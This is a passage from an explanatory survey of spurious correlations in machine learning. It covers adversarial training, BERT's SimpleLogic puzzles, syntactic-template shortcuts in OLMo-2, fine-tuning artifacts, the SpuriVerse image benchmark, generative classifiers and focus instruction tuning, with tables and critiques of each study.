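Scale matters under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, however. If the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it alone gives the same predictions with a third of the penalty. A change big enough to corrupt the core feature is then too small to do much to the spurious one. (The numbers in this example are not from the paper.)

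In simulations, stronger $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks during training made the model rely more on spurious features. Under strong $\ell_1$ attacks, the spurious share of the squared weights leveled off at the spurious share of the features, so the model weighted core and spurious features alike. Models that used the spurious features were always more vulnerable when the correlation changed.

### Evidence from photographs

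Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which cover two network sizes, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and five budgets for each attack type. They compared two shifted test sets. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs, which degrades the object and its background but preserves the correlation between them. ObjectNet has photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

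Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, for instance from 75.8% to 56.1% for a ResNet50 with the largest $\ell_2$ budget. The team therefore divided each network's accuracy on each shifted dataset by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio was about the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower for the adversarially trained ones. They conclude that adversarial training harms robustness to natural shifts only where the shift breaks a spurious correlation.

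This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Rotations and viewpoints change how the object looks, so ObjectNet doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Dividing by ImageNet accuracy may also not fully correct for the networks' different accuracies. If every network lost 40 points on ObjectNet, the ratio would be 47% for a network with 76% on ImageNet and 29% for one with 56%, even if both relied on backgrounds equally. A fairer control would be an ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy as the adversarially trained one.

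Tests that change only the background avoid the first problem. ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two cases. On Waterbirds, the team trained a new final layer on each network's frozen representations and measured the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups. The table shows how many networks had a larger gap than an ordinarily trained network of the same size.

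| Test | Trained against $\ell_2$ attacks | Trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The pattern is clear for $\ell_2$. A ResNet50 trained with the largest budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy on ImageNet-9 when the background no longer matched the class, while the ordinary network lost 9.7%. For $\ell_\infty$, 5 or 6 out of 10 is about what we would expect if the training had no effect on reliance on backgrounds, although inaccurate networks also have less accuracy to lose. The theory predicts this difference between the two attacks when the spurious features are not much larger in scale than the core ones.

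A further experiment shows that a spurious feature can even protect a network from attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 images of five classes red and most images of the other five green, then trained networks in the ordinary way. The more strongly tint was correlated with class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, provided the test images had the same correlation. The tint raised a color channel by a quarter of its full range, which a small perturbation can't undo. The claim that attacks succeed because networks learn spurious features is therefore at best incomplete. Many successful attacks exploit features that small perturbations can easily change, and a network that avoids these features may rely more on a background that is harder to change.

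### When the trade-off disappears

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, agree that the trade-off exists but find that it depends on the data. They study linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature, each normally distributed around a positive or negative mean. A feature's separability is the squared distance of its mean from zero, measured in units of its noise. To keep the mathematics tractable, they replace adversarial training with two stages, first fitting a classifier to clean data and then fitting a second classifier to data perturbed against the first. The test data are balanced so that the spurious feature does not help predict the label.

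Both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can lower accuracy on the balanced data when the correlation is severe and the spurious feature is more separable, as Moayeri and colleagues would predict. But $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can raise accuracy when the correlation is moderate, or when it is severe and the core feature is more separable. The $\ell_2$ perturbations showed no consistent benefit.

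The paper shows its results as color maps, using a budget of 0.01, which is tiny compared with the noise's standard deviation of 1. The next table gives accuracies on balanced data that are not from the paper. They are calculated with the paper's two-stage setup, but with larger budgets of 0.14 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.2 for $\ell_2$ to make the effects visible.

| Spurious feature agrees with label | Core mean | Spurious mean | Clean training | $\ell_\infty$ perturbations | $\ell_2$ perturbations |
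|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 96.4% | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 63.0% | 56.3% | 56.1% |

Adversarial perturbations can have two opposing effects. They make every example harder to classify, so a second source of evidence becomes more valuable, which favors the spurious feature. But an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation also reduces both weights by about the same amount, so the smaller weight loses a larger share of its value. If the smaller weight is on the spurious feature, this can outweigh the first effect. An $\ell_2$ perturbation reduces each weight in proportion to its size, so only the first effect remains. In these examples, the gains from $\ell_\infty$ perturbations are a fraction of a point, while the loss in the last row is almost seven points.

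The two papers conflict mainly over $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In Moayeri and colleagues' theory, a model trained against these attacks may ignore the spurious feature, but they could not explain why some of their larger networks relied on backgrounds less after $\ell_\infty$ training than after ordinary training. Wang and colleagues' result is so far just a possible explanation, because they used only synthetic data with two features. Full adversarial training gave similar results on those data, but they note that separability is hard to measure in real images.

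The two papers' conditions also differ. Multiplying a feature and its noise by three makes the feature harder to attack, which matters in Moayeri and colleagues' theory, but leaves its separability unchanged. The unfavorable case is a real possibility for photographs with a strong background correlation, since spurious features are often easier to learn. Someone who trains a network to resist attacks should therefore remeasure its worst-group accuracy afterward, especially if the defense uses an $\ell_2$ budget.

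## Do large pretrained models still rely on spurious features?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a network on one labeled dataset, where they could name the spurious feature and count the exceptions. Large pretrained models learn from enormous collections of text and images and are then used for many different tasks. These models might rely less on spurious features because such broad data should contain exceptions to most correlations, but an experiment with BERT shows why breadth may not be enough.

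In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Honghua Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT can learn logical reasoning from examples. They created small puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle lists some facts ("Alice is smart") and some rules (if smart, then evil), and BERT must decide whether another statement ("Alice is evil") follows. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and takes at most six steps of reasoning. The adjectives have no meaning in the puzzles, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

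BERT is large enough to solve every such puzzle. The team proved this by setting its parameters by hand, so that the first layer reads the text and each later layer applies the rules whose conditions already hold. A network built this way with $n$ layers can handle $n-2$ steps of reasoning, and the 12-layer version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

To train an ordinary BERT, the team generated puzzles in two ways. In the rule-first method, they picked facts and rules at random and then worked out the answer. In the label-first method, they chose at random which adjectives were true of Alice, then picked facts and rules consistent with that. Each method produced 560,000 puzzles and can produce any puzzle in the class. The table gives BERT's accuracy by the number of reasoning steps.

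| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Label-first, slightly altered | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

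The rules of logic don't change with the method used to generate the puzzles, so a network that had learned them would do well in every row. Training on both kinds of puzzle didn't solve the problem either, since accuracy fell again when the team changed the label-first method to produce more alternative proofs.

### Why the clues are hard to remove

Honghua Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to statistical features, which are properties of a puzzle that correlate with its answer. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so statements in puzzles with many rules are more often true. In the rule-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of puzzles with 80. The label-first data also contains the correlation, but with a different pattern.

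To test whether BERT used this clue, the team discarded puzzles until the answers were balanced for each number of rules up to 80. On six-step puzzles, the BERT trained on the original rule-first data scored 88.3% on the balanced set, down from 95.5%. Training on balanced puzzles instead raised accuracy on six-step label-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%. BERT's use of the number of rules therefore explains part of the failure. The team suspects that other statistical features explain the rest, but some of it could also come from BERT learning a nearly correct procedure that fails on certain long proofs.

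Balancing gets expensive quickly. If a share $p$ of the puzzles with some property has the answer "true", and $p$ is above one half, balancing keeps all the false ones and equally many true ones. To end up with as many puzzles as before, someone has to generate

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. Among rule-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so $k$ is about 5.5. If the average rule length is also between 2.65 and 2.75 (counting each fact as a rule of length one), 97.5% are true and $k$ is 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, $k$ is 56. This is subsampling with an unmanageable number of groups, and nobody has a complete list of the features that define them.

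Even after pretraining, BERT still needed fine-tuning data that included counterexamples to spurious correlations. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pretrained language models were robust because they generalized well from a few counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, they performed as badly as models trained from scratch.

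The puzzle experiment used a model that is tiny by current standards, but high scores are also hard to interpret in newer work. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports large accuracy gains from fine-tuning on generated problems about cause and effect. It notes that an earlier paper with similar gains had not checked whether they came from reasoning or shortcuts.

### Sentence structure as a clue

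Language models might also learn to associate a sentence's grammar with its topic. Suppose most geography questions in the training data share one syntactic template, a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. A model might then answer "France" to any sentence about Paris that fits the template, even if the sentence asks about food.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements of fact. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a film's genre, had its own template. For example, a typical statement about countries said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The models then had to complete statements written in either their usual template or the template for another type of fact. The table gives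 accuracy for the versions of OLMo-2 that had already learned to follow instructions.

| Wording of the statement | 1B, usual template | 1B, other template | 13B, usual template | 13B, other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
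| Paraphrase with different grammar | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

Changing the template cut accuracy by about half, and the larger model did no better. In their usual template, the models also completed statements containing antonyms almost as accurately as statements containing synonyms, even though antonyms reverse the meaning. The larger model did much better on paraphrases, as long as the type of fact stayed the same.

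These fine-tuned models had low accuracy when random words filled the template, so the template alone was not enough. The paper's opening example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of them.

The large drop is also harder to interpret than it looks. The team deliberately kept the wording neutral to avoid revealing the subject, so a statement that Paris has an association with something doesn't specify whether the answer should be a country, a continent or something else. In training, the template was a legitimate clue to the kind of answer required. When the statement uses another type's template, it is unclear why "France" should be the only correct completion.

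Shaib and colleagues also tested released models on FlanV2, a collection of tasks that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. For each input, they sorted the templates by whether the model answered correctly, and treated those it got wrong as belonging to another domain. They then replaced words with synonyms and measured accuracy again. On a task about the sentiment of short messages, GPT-4o scored 69% with the templates it had originally answered correctly and 36% with those it had got wrong. OLMo-2-7B scored 85% and 48%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both.

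But a synonym hardly changes a question, so templates that failed before tend to fail again, whatever the reason. The sorting therefore makes some drop likely even in a model that doesn't associate grammar with subject. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

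### Artifacts in fine-tuning data

Developers often fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, and these may share irrelevant properties. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such properties in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers, while DPO and KTO also use bad answers and train the model to prefer the good ones.

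The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models, first with 10% and then with 90% of the data affected. It omits two writing tasks on which average accuracy never exceeded 13.3%.

| Task and artifact in the good answers | Supervised | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, certain words always present | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Arithmetic, result always from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
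| Questions on a document, certain words always present | 46.6% → 46.9% | 31.1% → 30.6% | 30.5% → 30.7% |
| Questions on a document, date always present | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Questions on a document, answer never near the start | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
| Questions on a document, always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |
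| Writing, tiny vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 38.4% → 39.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% |

Irrelevant words and dates made almost no difference to accuracy. This is weak evidence of robustness because the artifact is in the answer, not the question, and a model can add an unnecessary date and still answer correctly.

Accuracy fell most when nearly all the good answers were "no answer". In that case, supervised fine-tuning lost 36 points, and its largest model fell furthest, from 47.2% to 7.0%. The paper describes this method as the stronger choice for questions about documents. The method usually had the highest accuracy, but it was also the most sensitive to the two artifacts that substantially reduced accuracy. The experiment has no models fine-tuned on clean data, so we can't tell how much harm the artifacts had already done at 10%.

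### Cues in photographs

Vision-language models answer questions about images. Such a model may answer that it is raining when a picture shows a person with an umbrella, even though the sun is visible. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 such cases from real photographs.

They started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those attributions. For each of the 194, the team generated ten images with the misleading cue and ten without it. They kept a case if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. The next table gives results for six of the 15 models they then tested. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same sources.

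| Model | Original photographs with cue | Generated images with cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's score on the original photographs is low by design, because the team chose photographs that it got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative. None of the 15 did better than guessing on these photographs, so models from different companies seem to give the same wrong answers.

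Yang and colleagues conclude that the cue explains the accuracy gap between these questions and ordinary ones. But the ordinary questions differ in other ways and may just be easier. Comparing generated images with and without the cue is a better test, and the team used it to choose the cases. Because of that selection, the benchmark doesn't measure how often spurious cues mislead a model in ordinary use. Some cases also may not involve correlations. A model that mistakes a mannequin for a person, for instance, may just be unable to tell them apart.

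Asking the models to reason step by step raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 25.0%, but did not help the two smaller models tested. Asking them to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them worked better, raising accuracy to 41.9% for GPT-4o, 50.0% for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and 51.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. None of the three lost more than two points on ordinary questions.

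The team also fine-tuned the Llama and Qwen models on some of the cases and tested them on others, so the cues in the test were not in the fine-tuning data. The table gives the results.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, new cues | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, new cues | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original photographs with cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
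| Generated images with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on new cues but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to look at the whole scene, and that they normally need shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. Another possibility is that the models learned to avoid obvious answers, since the most obvious answer was wrong in every fine-tuning example. That would also raise accuracy on new cues and lower it elsewhere. BERT similarly learned a new shortcut, about passive sentences, from the additions to HANS.

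These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *SpatialChain* (2026) tests some newer ones on questions about the positions of objects in images. Its "shortcut rate" is the share of correct answers for which a language model acting as judge rates the reasoning as unfaithful. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 24.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 37.3% with GPT-5.6. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 39.0% and 54.6% with the same two judges, respectively.

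The two judges rank the models similarly but disagree considerably on how common the problem is. The rate also doesn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose if a correlation changed. A model can give a poor explanation for an answer it reached by reliable means.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

An ordinary classifier learns the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of a label given an input. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the input given the label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

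$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\, p(y')}.$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that a generative classifier can't rely on the spurious feature alone. An ordinary classifier can achieve a low loss on most waterbirds by learning only that they appear over water. A generative model has to assign a high probability to every part of the photograph, including the bird, so it has to learn the features of both the bird and the water.

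For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to estimate the noise in a corrupted picture. To classify a photograph, the method adds noise to it and measures how well the model estimates that noise when given each possible label. The label with the smallest average error wins. For text, they put a marker for the label before the first word and trained a language model to predict the words that follow:

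$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y).$$

The classifier runs the model once per label and picks the label that makes the text most probable.

All the models in the main comparison started from random weights, and the team chose settings without using group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy on familiar data in parentheses. For the tumor images, the first figure is accuracy at a new hospital instead. For the satellite images, the worst group is the region with the lowest accuracy in images from later years.

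| Dataset | ERM | Best specialized classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% (88.8%) | 32.9% (88.1%) | 79.4% (96.8%) |
| CelebA | 50.5% (92.4%) | 68.9% (94.1%) | 69.4% (91.2%) |
| Tumor images | 78.3% (95.2%) | 78.3% (95.2%) | 90.8% (98.3%) |
| Satellite images | 27.5% (51.1%) | 31.8% (52.1%) | 35.8% (62.8%) |
| CivilComments | 53.3% (90.6%) | 58.1% (90.1%) | 61.4% (79.8%) |

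The generative classifier's improvement on Waterbirds is very large, but its lead over class balancing on CelebA is only half a point. On CivilComments, it is eight points more accurate than ERM in the worst group but almost 11 points less accurate on average. ERM does much worse on Waterbirds here than in earlier experiments because it had no pretraining. Pretrained networks with a new last layer did better on Waterbirds and CelebA, although they used group labels. The results therefore don't show that generative classifiers would beat the best pretrained ones.

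Two further tests support the explanation. On CivilComments, the ordinary classifier's gradient on majority examples quickly shrank toward zero, as gradient starvation predicts. The generative classifier's gradients stayed similar for majority and minority examples, so both kept contributing to learning. Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary text classifier to predict the words as well as the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without the extra task and 61.4% for a generative classifier of the same size. Learning to model the text was therefore not enough to improve worst-group accuracy, and the classifier also had to use $p(x \mid y)$ to choose the label.

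Modeling both features doesn't explain why the classifier relies more on the bird than on the background. Li and colleagues studied this with a linear generative classifier. With enough data, it weights each independent feature by the difference between the feature's averages in the two classes, divided by its variance within a class.

Suppose the core feature is 1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its weight is $2/0.15^2$, or about 89. A spurious feature of $B$ or $-B$ that matches the label 90% of the time has class averages of $\pm 0.8B$ and a variance of $0.36B^2$, so its weight is about $4.4/B$. It contributes about 4.4 to the output however large $B$ is, because a larger $B$ increases its variance as well as its average. In an ordinary linear classifier, by contrast, a larger $B$ lets the spurious feature provide the same margin with a smaller weight.

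The advantage depends on a reliable core feature. If the noise in the core feature has a standard deviation of 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6, not much more than the spurious feature's 4.4. The classifier would then misclassify about 37% of new minority examples. (These calculations are not in the paper.) In Li and colleagues' simulation with that much noise, the generative classifier did consistently worse than logistic regression.

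Li and colleagues say these classifiers, especially the diffusion models, currently take too much computation to be practical. Language models usually answer a question by predicting $p(y \mid x)$, even though they learned to generate text. Li and colleagues suggest using $p(x \mid y)$ instead for tasks such as reasoning, but have not tested this.

### Instructions about which features to use

Someone who can name a spurious feature could tell a language model to ignore it. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, train models to follow such instructions. In their method, focus instruction tuning, the prompt includes an added sentence that names a feature to use, a feature to ignore, or one of each.

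The correct answer in training depends on this instruction. If the instruction is to use the core feature or ignore a spurious one, the target is the true label. If it is to use a spurious feature, the target is the label associated with that feature. The same input can have different correct answers, so the model can't ignore the instruction.

The team tested this on a version of MultiNLI in which each genre of text, such as fiction or travel, was paired with one of the three labels. Genre did not predict the true label in training. The paired label was correct 90% of the time in some tests and only 10% in others. On genres absent from training, the models stayed above 80% accuracy when told to use the meaning or ignore the genre.

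A second test used BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. In one, a man and a woman are at an interview for an engineering job, and the model has to say which of them asked a technical question. After training on instructions about six kinds of social bias, the models did about as well on three other kinds as on those six.

The main baseline makes the method look better than it should. Lamb and colleagues trained it on the same inputs and target answers but left out the instructions, so nothing in its input indicated which of several answers was correct. The method also beat ordinary prompting with four examples, which is a fairer comparison. In the MultiNLI training data, genre was unrelated to the label, so the MultiNLI experiment shows that a model can follow instructions about a feature, but not that it can unlearn a correlation from its training data.

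The team found no significant change in how well the models followed general instructions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than one percentage point. But the models had scored only about 30% beforehand, and guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the test could hardly have detected a loss.

The user still has to name the feature. The warning in the SpuriVerse experiment did not require this or any additional training, but accuracy on the photographs with the warning was at most about 52%.

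### Why groups are hard to define

Broad training has reduced some failures. GPT-4o did much better on HANS than BERT, and the larger OLMo-2 models handled paraphrases better than the smallest one. Sarridis and colleagues found that, among models that match images with text, the size and curation of the training data predicted robustness more reliably than model size did. But the photographs in SpuriVerse misled models with very broad training, and a capable model could still learn a bad rule when fine-tuned on narrow data.

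Group DRO is difficult to use on such models because it requires the label and spurious attribute of every training example. A language model is trained mainly to predict the next word, so its training text has no single set of labels from which to form groups. If a developer chose a task and listed only 20 yes-or-no attributes, each label would have more than a million possible attribute combinations, most with few or no examples. Yang and colleagues also consider it impractical to annotate attributes across web-scale data.

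People outside the company that trained a model often can't see the training data, so they can't tell which groups were common in it or whether it contained a particular correlation. That is why Shaib and colleagues could not establish the cause of GPT-4o's errors.

Engineers can still measure worst-group accuracy on a chosen task, because they need group labels only for the test data. For example, an engineer who suspects that a model uses umbrellas to predict rain can collect pictures of umbrellas in sunshine and test the model on them. Fine-tuning on balanced examples of that task may also help, but someone has to think of the cue first.
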